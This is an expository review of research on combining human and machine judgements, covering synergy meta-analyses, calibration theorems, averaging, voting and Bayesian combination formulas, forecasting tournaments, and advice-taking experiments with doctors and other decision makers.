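A working system needs some way to tell which type a case belongs to, although the proofs by Donahue and colleagues do not require this. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that are "indistinguishable" to a whole class of models. Within such a group, the covariance between any of these models' predictions and the outcome is at most a small tolerance, α, in absolute value. If an expert's predictions do vary with the outcome within the group, the expert is adding information that those models cannot.

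The method sorts past cases into such groups and, in each group, fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. The formula's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × (covariance between expert and outcome)² − 2α.

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model can predict which. A doctor is right about 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. The covariance between the doctor's judgement and the patients' actual condition is 0.1, so with α at zero the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Giving everyone a probability of 50% produces a squared error of 0.25, and using the doctor's judgement reduces it to 0.21.

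Alur and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms to detect a collapsed lung. All eight gave a positive answer on the same 148 X-rays. Three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in this group, so their judgements provided information that the algorithms' answers did not.

Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist on these X-rays, however, would have helped little or made the results worse. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 ill ones, a net gain of one correct answer. Switching to the second would have lost nine. The radiologists' verdicts are more useful for adjusting a probability. For example, a negative verdict from the first radiologist lowers the chance of a collapsed lung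 from 72% to 49%. Even these figures may overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because the "correct" answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may make the same mistakes.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen class of models, so a better model might make the expert unnecessary. It also requires past cases with both expert judgements and known outcomes, and depends on future cases resembling them.

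### Why confidence is not enough

Following whichever member is more confident requires no such records, but it can fail even when both members are perfectly calibrated, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In a small example based on their proof, a human and a machine both estimate, for each of 100 patients, the probability of having a disease, and answer "ill" if it is above 50%.

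| Patients | Machine's probability | Human's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 20% | Ill |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 24 | 0% | 20% | Healthy |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | Ill |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 24 | 20% | 0% | Healthy |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | Healthy |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the machine gives ten patients a 60% probability of being ill, and six of them are. Each member is right about 90 of the 100 patients, and they are never wrong about the same one, so always choosing the member who is right would give 100 correct answers. But for all 12 ill patients, the member who is wrong is 80% confident and the member who is right is only 60% confident. Following the more confident member gives the wrong answer for all 12 and the right answer for the other 88, fewer than either member gets right alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers.

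A member can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on the cases where the other member disagrees. In the example, the patient is always ill when the human gives a probability of 20% and the machine gives 60%.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If the rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the *least* accurate member, it must in effect always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Following that other member is then safe because a calibrated member is never wrong when certain. This exception would allow one member to decide and the other to overrule only obvious mistakes.

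The theorem shows only that calibration alone cannot guarantee that combining probabilities will succeed, not that it usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that can make combinations work. One is that the members' predictions are independent, as in a jury whose members each make up their own mind, but nobody can generally ensure this for a human and a machine. The other is that the combination is learned from past cases, using how the two sets of predictions relate to each other and to the truth. In the example, a patient is ill whenever neither member gives a probability of zero, and a rule that learned this from the records would score 100. The theorem also concerns only the number of right answers. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than using the less accurate member alone.

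### Designing a machine for its partner

So far, the machine has been fixed and the problem has been how to use it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design a machine for a person who either decides a case or hands it to the machine without checking the result. Human and machine each have only part of the information. In the paper's example, the human knows which row of this table a case belongs to, and the machine knows which column. Each cell shows the correct answer for one case, and all 16 cases are equally likely.

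| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Row 4** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The human's best answer is the average of the row. This is perfect for row 3 but poor for the others, and gives an average squared error of 204. An ordinary machine answers with the average of the column and has an error of 202. If the human keeps row 3 and hands the other rows to the machine, the error falls to 54.5.

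The machine's answers still allow for row 3, though it never receives those cases. In column 1, for example, it answers 14, but the average without row 3 is only 5.3. A machine designed only for rows 1, 2 and 4 reduces the combined error to 5.3. This second machine would be less accurate than the first if it handled every case alone, with an error of about 268, but it makes the combination much more accurate.

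In this model, handing over cases never does worse than using either member alone, because the human knows which of the two does better on average in each row. The theorem by Peng and colleagues leaves out this kind of joint knowledge. Real users may lack this knowledge, or may prefer to keep control even when the machine would do better.

Finding the best machine is also difficult. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. It is manageable in some situations, such as when either member has only a few pieces of information that the other lacks. A more practical approach is to release a general machine, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those and repeat. In simulations this often came close to the best design, but it can also get stuck on a worse one. In one example, the final machine gave high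 answers where the best design would have given low ones, and vice versa.

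## Do combinations beat the better member in experiments?

On average, combinations do not beat the better member, although results vary widely. The largest test of synergy is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. Every experiment measured the human alone, the machine alone and the two together, so each could test for both synergy and augmentation.

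### Putting different experiments on one scale

Some experiments measured the share of correct answers, others the size of an error or the quality of a text. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how much participants' scores vary. The formula is:

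g = J × (T − B) / s

T is the average score of the human and machine together, B is the average score of whatever they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. If people average 70% alone and 75% with a machine, with a standard deviation of 10 points and 20 people in each group, J is 0.98 and g is 0.49. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When a lower score is better, as with completion time, the sign is reversed so that a positive g always means the combination did better.

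The same g can reflect gains of different sizes. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, a gain of 1 point would give a g of about 0.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with four baselines. The 95% confidence interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data.

| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
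|---|---|---|
| The better member (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The machine alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse member | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The average combination therefore did better than its weaker member but worse than its stronger one. Machines clearly helped people, but on the measures the researchers chose, using the stronger member alone would have been better.

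### Which member was better alone

The result depended above all on whether the human or the machine was better to begin with.

| Better alone | Results | Synergy | Gain over the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Human | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

People gained more from the machine when it was better than they were. But those experiments showed no synergy on average, because the combination had to beat the machine, not just the unaided human.

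In the second row, both columns compare the combination with the human alone, so the two figures should be the same. They differ because Vaccaro and colleagues estimated each column in a model that also included the other 249 results. When they analysed the 121 results separately, both figures were 0.39.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine overall are also better at telling when to trust it. Their example is the experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong described earlier, which used hotel reviews and bird pictures. People were less accurate than the machine on hotel reviews (55% against 73%) and more accurate on bird pictures (81% against 73%), and the combination beat both the people and the machine only on the bird pictures.

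The switching rule suggests another reason for the difference. The weaker member finds it harder to contribute when the gap in accuracy between the two is wider. If human and machine errors were independent, only the human would be right on about 15 of every 100 hotel reviews, and only the machine on about 33. To beat the machine, people would have to overrule it more than 2.2 times as often when only they were right as when only the machine was. On bird pictures, only the human would be right in about 22 of every 100 cases, and only the machine in about 14. To beat their own score, people would have to adopt the machine's answer more than 1.6 times as often when only the machine was right as when only they were. People therefore had to be better at telling these cases apart on hotel reviews, even though they knew less about that task.

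### Decisions and creations

Synergy also varied with the type of task. In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Average synergy was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) across 336 results from decision tasks and 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) across 34 from creation tasks. The average for creation tasks is compatible with no synergy, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant.

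Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally between person and machine. An illustration, for example, needs an idea, which a person may supply, and much routine detail, which a machine can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made a complete decision, and any disagreement then had to be settled.

But people also seem to have usually been better than the machines in the creation experiments, since the combination beat the machine by 1.07 and the human by only 0.52. The advantage of creation tasks may therefore partly reflect which member was better alone, and 34 results are too few to separate the two explanations.

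Among decision tasks, the average was −0.53 for yes-or-no answers, −0.81 for numbers and 0.11 for choices among several categories. Combinations with simpler statistical models averaged −0.59, compared with −0.02 for deep learning, the family of methods behind most modern image and language systems. Researchers tend to use different models for different tasks, so these factors overlap, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested them one at a time.

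### Explanations, confidence and expertise

Many researchers have tried to improve combinations by having the machine explain its answers or show how confident it is. Neither feature made a statistically significant difference. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with displayed confidence and −0.29 without it. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and displayed confidence, and more to the type of task, the members' relative ability and the division of work.

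Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show whether this generally helps. Their four results averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one experiment, physical therapists corrected the features a machine used to assess patients. The machine's revised assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 87% without the corrections and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, people edited machine-drafted summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the machine's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

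### What the average covers

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The average therefore mostly reflects how well people decide with machine advice, which they often follow when it is wrong or ignore when it is right. The average provides little evidence about other arrangements, such as using a formula to average the human and machine judgements.

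Even for advice, the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Only about 2% of the variation between results comes from sampling error. The rest comes from differences in the tasks, the people, the machines and the way they worked together. The underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 140 showed synergy. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, reviewed studies from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that affect joint performance, many of which affect each other. If they are right, no single factor will explain much of the variation.

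The way the researchers measured synergy also makes it slightly harder to detect. When the human and the machine are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher in an experiment, and the higher score becomes the baseline even if luck raised it. This can make a small gain look like a loss, but it cannot explain the large losses where the machine was much better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured studies showing synergy. But they found larger gains over the human alone in smaller experiments, which can happen when studies without a gain go unpublished. The augmentation figure of 0.64 may therefore be too high.

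The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that one member cannot do alone, because that member would have no score to compare. Most experiments measured average performance, which can hide rare but disastrous errors. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if involving a doctor prevented a few of those errors.

### Feedback on the right answer

Most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded how each experiment was run. Participants typically judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case or, occasionally, after a batch of cases.

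Participants who get no feedback cannot tell whether they were wrong to overrule the machine. Explanations may not help much either, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. With feedback, people could learn which kinds of cases the machine gets wrong and which explanations to distrust.

Berger and colleagues compared average synergy with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

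| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Machine explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The analysis started from even odds that feedback was associated with synergy. Across all the results, the odds rose to only 2.4 to 1. They rose to 21 to 1 where the machine explained its answers and fell slightly where it did not. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from explanations, since most of the experiments that offered explanations gave people no way to check them.

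The evidence is tentative. Only 24 results, from at most five papers, combined feedback with explanations, and their average of 0.30 is compatible with no synergy. More importantly, none of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes any one of those factors a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a combination of them or an unrecorded factor.

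They also looked at three studies with records of individual cases. Participants learned to follow a machine that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This would reduce the loss from ignoring good advice. To achieve synergy, participants would also have to learn when the machine was wrong.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), Ahn and colleagues had participants make predictions with a machine's help and told some of them the true outcomes. This feedback reduced errors in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was smaller and not statistically significant. Making the model easier to understand did not improve accuracy. Feedback increased people's reliance on the machine much more than their accuracy.

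Berger and colleagues also cite a wider criticism by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right answer. Poor results in those experiments are not good evidence that people use advice badly. They may still predict results in the many workplaces that provide equally little information because people learn the correct answer late or never.

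### Experiments with language models

The machines in the 2024 meta-analysis were mostly classifiers and other predictive models, but generative AI has not changed the result on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, the later meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found average synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) and average augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). The synergy figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without the eight most unusual of these, average synergy is −0.20.

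In the earlier meta-analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The newer result does not indicate that this improvement continued. But the two sets of experiments cover different tasks, so the figures do not show that synergy has become harder to achieve.

As before, people gained more from the machine when it was better than they were. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone, and dividing the work was associated with both larger gains and better synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these as ideas for future experiments because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so a few apparent effects will arise by chance.

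AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer meta-analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. An agent built on a different company's model checked 30 decisions at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The meta-analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested in them were probably out of date by October 2026.

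In the newer data, generative AI alone outperformed people on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally on creation tasks. If synergy depends on the gap between the members' performance, it should still be more likely on creation tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) likewise found almost no difference between people and AI in 28 studies of creative work (g = −0.05). People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.27), which is augmentation, but the review did not compare the combination with AI alone.

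Holzner and colleagues also found that the ideas of people who used AI were much less varied than those of people who did not (−0.86). This drawback does not show up when researchers score each idea separately. If a company asks 50 employees to use AI to come up with product ideas, it might get better ideas on average but fewer distinct ones to choose from.

There is little evidence on language models in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and together they suggested that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one. But the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In studies that also tested the model alone, the combination did not always do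 better than the model. A broader analysis of 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination rarely beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

Some individual experiments do show synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the task was to decide how much stock to order, starting from the recommendation of a standard mathematical formula. The experiment compared people using the formula, a language model using the formula, and a combination in which the language model used the formula and a person then made the final decision. Averaged over three versions of the task, the combination scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 of the better of the other two. Because the people working without the language model also had the formula, the result doesn't show how much the combination improves on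 unaided human judgement.

Researchers can also make synergy more likely through the tasks they choose. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems meant to require both a person and an AI. They kept a type of problem only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its examples and each of several leading models solved no more than 10%. They also included tedious work and time-sensitive scoring to put people working alone at a disadvantage. The models alone solved 0.67% of the problems, while the 45 programmers solved 18.89% alone and 31.11% with AI. These figures show that people can contribute a great deal where models fail, but they don't measure how often such problems arise in ordinary programming.

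## What happens when separate judgements are combined by a formula?

The human and the machine judge each case without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed formula combines the two judgements. The result can be more accurate than either judgement alone, even when one member is clearly weaker, but only if the formula accounts for how accurate each member is and how much their errors overlap. The formula applies the same weights every time, unlike people who combine the two judgements in their heads. Clinicians who did this in the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* averaged 82% to 85% with an AI that scored 90% alone. But the formula's weights stay the same even in an unusual case where they are wrong.

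### Averaging

Suppose a manager forecasts that a shop will sell 110 coats, a model forecasts 94, and the shop sells 100. The average of the two forecasts is 102, which is closer than either. Here the errors were in opposite directions, but averaging can also help when they usually are not. Over any set of forecasts:

error of the average = (H + M) / 2 − D / 4

H and M are the average squared errors of the human and the machine, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. For the coats, H is 100, M is 36 and D is 256, so the squared error of the average forecast is (100 + 36)/2 − 256/4 = 68 − 64 = 4.

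If the two members are equally accurate, the average beats both unless their forecasts are identical. If one is more accurate, the average beats it only if the gap between H and M is less than half of D. When the gap is larger, the better member needs more weight. The best weight for the weaker member is ½ − gap/(2D), or zero if the gap is at least as large as D, when its disagreements no longer contain anything useful.

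Suppose the manager's squared error is 130 and the model's is 100, a gap of 30:

| Squared difference between forecasts (D) | Error of the equal average | Best weight on the manager | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 35% | 88 |
| 40 | 105 | 12.5% | 99 |
| 30 | 107.5 | 0% | 100 |

In the first row, equal weights do almost as well as the best ones. This matters because nobody knows the best weights in advance, and estimates from a few past cases can be badly wrong.

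An early argument for equal weights came from business forecasting. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five forecasting situations in which companies could use both a simple statistical model and a manager's judgement. The combination showed synergy in all five, meaning that it did better than either one alone. On average it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better single forecast, a relative gain of 16%. They proposed a rule that anyone could apply, "50% model + 50% manager". The models of 1990 were simple, however, so managers probably had more to add than they would to a modern model.

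### Voting

If a human and a machine each answer only yes or no, a rule based only on their overall accuracy should always follow the more accurate one. The pair is then exactly as accurate as its better member.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose asking a second person to cast the deciding vote only when the first person and the machine disagree. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, and their errors are independent. The first person and the machine disagree on 38% of cases, so each case needs 1.38 human judgements on average, and the final answers are 82.6% accurate. A majority vote among three people would be 78.4% accurate and would need 2.42 judgements per case even if the third person voted only to break ties. On a range of real datasets, Berger and colleagues also found that their method was more accurate than majority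 votes among people and took less human work.

The advantage of a majority vote over the machine alone disappears as the machine improves. Two people who are each right 70% of the time should outvote a machine only if it is right less than about 84.5% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so a bank or hospital would do better to follow the machine alone.

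### Bayesian combination

Bayesian combination treats each judgement as evidence and calculates the probability of an answer given all of it. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy before either assessment. A doctor then gives a 70% probability of illness (odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33) and a machine gives 80% (odds of 4 to 1). If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are the product, 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which is a probability of about 90%.

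Averaging would give only 75%. Two independent signs of illness make a stronger case than either does alone, but an average can never exceed the higher of the two estimates.

But suppose the doctor's 70% comes entirely from a scan, and the machine used the same scan plus a blood test. The scan multiplies the odds by 2.33 and the blood test by 1.71, which gives the machine's odds of 4. The doctor has no evidence that the machine lacks, so the right answer remains 80%. Multiplying the doctor's odds by the machine's would count the scan twice (2.33 × 2.33 × 1.71 = 9.33) and give 90% again. To correct this, the rule must divide by the odds that the shared evidence supports:

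| Evidence that both used | Calculation | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 × 4 | 90% |
| Enough on its own for 60% | 2.33 × 4 ÷ 1.5 | 86% |
| Everything the doctor has | 2.33 × 4 ÷ 2.33 | 80% |

The doctor and the machine report 70% and 80% in every row, so nobody can tell from those numbers alone which row applies. Someone has to know what evidence the doctor and the machine share, or estimate it from past cases.

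The doctor and the machine also start from the same probability. If 10% of patients have a disease, and the doctor estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it while the machine estimates 40%, both estimates have been raised by evidence about that patient. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the correct combined probability is 72%, well above either estimate.

### People and image classifiers

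In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a Bayesian model that combines human and machine judgements and learns how far they overlap. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs, from 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven", at four levels of noise. 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on distorted images, gave a probability for every category.

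The method assumes that each member's answers come from hidden scores. It uses images with known answers to estimate how strongly the scores are correlated, then calculates the most likely category for new images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairing a person with a network therefore adds more new information than pairing two people or two networks.

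Steyvers and colleagues compared each mixed pair with a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their model, beating both is harder than achieving synergy, which only requires beating the better single member, because a second classifier of the same kind and quality always helps unless its scores are perfectly correlated with the first's. Many mixed pairs did better than both. A person paired with AlexNet, an older network, sometimes did worse than two people because AlexNet was too inaccurate.

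Across 320 comparisons, human-machine pairs did best only within what Steyvers and colleagues call a "relatively narrow band" of differences in accuracy. Their formulas give a rough estimate of its width. At the correlations they used to predict the band, a network right on 90% of images gains more from a person than from another network only if the person is right on at least 69%. For a person right on 90% to gain more from a network than from another person, the network must be right on about three-quarters. If human and machine scores were uncorrelated, a person right on only 36% could still be the better partner for the 90% network.

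Confidence mattered most on difficult images. On the most distorted images, the combination was 63.6% accurate when it used only the two members' chosen categories, and 74.8% accurate when it also used their confidence and a record of the categories each tended to confuse. On the least distorted images, the same information raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%. People's confidence ratings helped about as much as the record of their typical mistakes, and are much easier to collect.

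*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adapts the method to language models by deriving confidence from perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. Answers with lower perplexity get higher confidence.

### Doctors and language models

A diagnosis can be any of tens of thousands of disorders, and two doctors may describe the same one in different words. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine such diagnoses. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

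The method first matches every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then earns one point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The method multiplies these points by the weight of the physician or model that made the list, then adds them across lists. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot, asthma and pneumonia. With a weight of one each, the clot ranks first with 1.5 points and pneumonia second with 1.33.

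Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Every member starts with a weight of 1. After each case, a member that was right gains weight equal to the share of the group that was wrong. In a group of four, a member gains 0.75 for being the only one right and nothing if everyone was right. The physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed too few cases for a separate one. Learned weights usually did better than equal ones, but groups with equal weights also generally beat individual physicians and models.

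Combining one physician with any one of the five models was more accurate than using either alone, even though four of the models were better than the average physician. The best model gained the least from being combined with a physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician.

This is because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas models often made the same mistakes as each other. With so many possible diagnoses, wrong answers are spread across many options, while correct answers match and so gain weight when combined. This cannot happen on a yes-or-no question,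 where any two wrong answers are the same.

These results probably overstate the benefit in practice. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound. They combined existing answers, so no physician acted on a combined diagnosis. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The best model gained least from a physician, so stronger models may gain even less.

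### Forecasting

Forecasting suits formulas because forecasters give probabilities, which can later be checked against what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

By late 2026, the best AI programs were about as accurate as the best people on standard forecasting questions. In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the top ten programs by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

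A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem. Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and programs answer the same questions at the same time.

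Averaging works best when two forecasters are equally accurate but disagree. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, professionals did better than the programs on 64% of the questions both answered, but many of the programs' wins were by larger margins. This suggests that the two teams struggled with different questions and that averaging their forecasts would have helped. Metaculus only scored the teams against each other, so it did not test such an average.

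Tests that merged human and machine forecasts have had mixed results. The most encouraging is *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which compared an AI program with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the program 0.126. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the program, did better than either alone. Some traders may use AI themselves, so the market price may not be purely human judgement.

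Human judgement added almost nothing to flu forecasts in one study. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined a prediction market's forecasts with FluSight, a forecast that merges several flu models. The best weight for the market was zero by the Brier score and another standard measure. By a third measure, the best weight was 18%, but the improvement was negligible.

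Merging also failed in a test of business foresight. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had language models, 346 managers and three investors compare 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts raised, and no human's exceeded 0.45. Merging the best human ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

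*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that the forecasts of leading models are highly correlated, which limits what another model can add and leaves room for people to contribute. But a formula that ignores skill can make the combined forecast much worse. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team made by merging all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while one made from the top ten trailed by 0.26.

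### Costs

A formula that combines human and machine judgements needs both for every case, so it saves no human work unless the rule calls for human judgement only in selected cases. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If a program is about as accurate as the team, the small improvement from adding the team's forecasts may not be worth the money and time.

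Weights also become outdated when the machine changes. Weights based on the Metaculus results of mid-2025 would have given the programs far too little influence a year later. A new model can also share different errors with people than the old one did, even if its overall accuracy is the same. To update the weights, an organisation needs recent cases with both judgements and known outcomes, which may take months or years to collect. Zöller and colleagues say that using their weights in hospitals depends on reliable records of past performance. Equal weights don't require records, but they work badly when one member is much better than the other.

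The human and machine judgements must also be made separately. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the programs to prevent copying. If a person privately consults a language model similar to the one supplying the machine's judgement, the formula may count the same evidence twice. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, lists how to manage correlation between human and machine forecasts among the main research gaps.

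People may also report strategically. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example uses its averaging formula for another applicant. The officer believes the risk is 18% and knows that the model estimated 10%. An honest report gives an average of 14%, just under the bank's 15% limit, and the bank grants the loan. The officer can have the loan refused by reporting 26%, which raises the average to 18%. Hiding the model's estimate makes this harder, but an experienced officer may be able to guess it.

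The bank could reward officers for the accuracy of their own estimates, using the Brier score. This score is "strictly proper", meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the expected penalty for exaggerating is only the square of the exaggeration. Reporting 26% instead of 18% would worsen the officer's expected score from 0.148 to 0.154, which may not deter them much. Also, the bank only learns whether a borrower defaults if it makes the loan, so an officer whose exaggeration gets a loan refused would never receive a score for it.

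## What happens when the machine advises and a person decides?

Machine advice usually makes people more accurate, but less accurate than they could be, because they follow some wrong advice and ignore some right advice. This arrangement, in which the machine advises and a person makes the final decision, is the most studied form of computer in the loop. Researchers often call it a judge-advisor system.

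### From first judgement to final decision

A typical experiment has three steps. The person studies a case and gives a first answer. The machine's answer then appears, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation. Finally, the person keeps the first answer or switches to the machine's. If the answer is a number, the person can also settle somewhere in between, and researchers can measure how far the advice moved them:

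weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone values a house at $300,000, sees a machine's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $330,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored it, and 1 means they adopted it.

In the other common version, the advice is on the screen from the start and the person gives only one answer. The German mammogram software uses both versions. Most research concerns advice shown after the person has given a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked for a first answer.

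People who see a machine's advice first may anchor on it and look for reasons to agree, without forming a view of their own. Asking them to answer before they see the advice should prevent this, though it takes more time. *From Tool to Teammate* tested both orders with 70 American doctors, six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group had the AI's analysis from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI along with the case, and received its analysis and a comparison with their answers.

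Doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the advice-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the most practical part of the task, choosing a final diagnosis and next steps. Committing to an answer beforehand did not protect doctors in this trial, and it may have made them harder to persuade when the AI was right.

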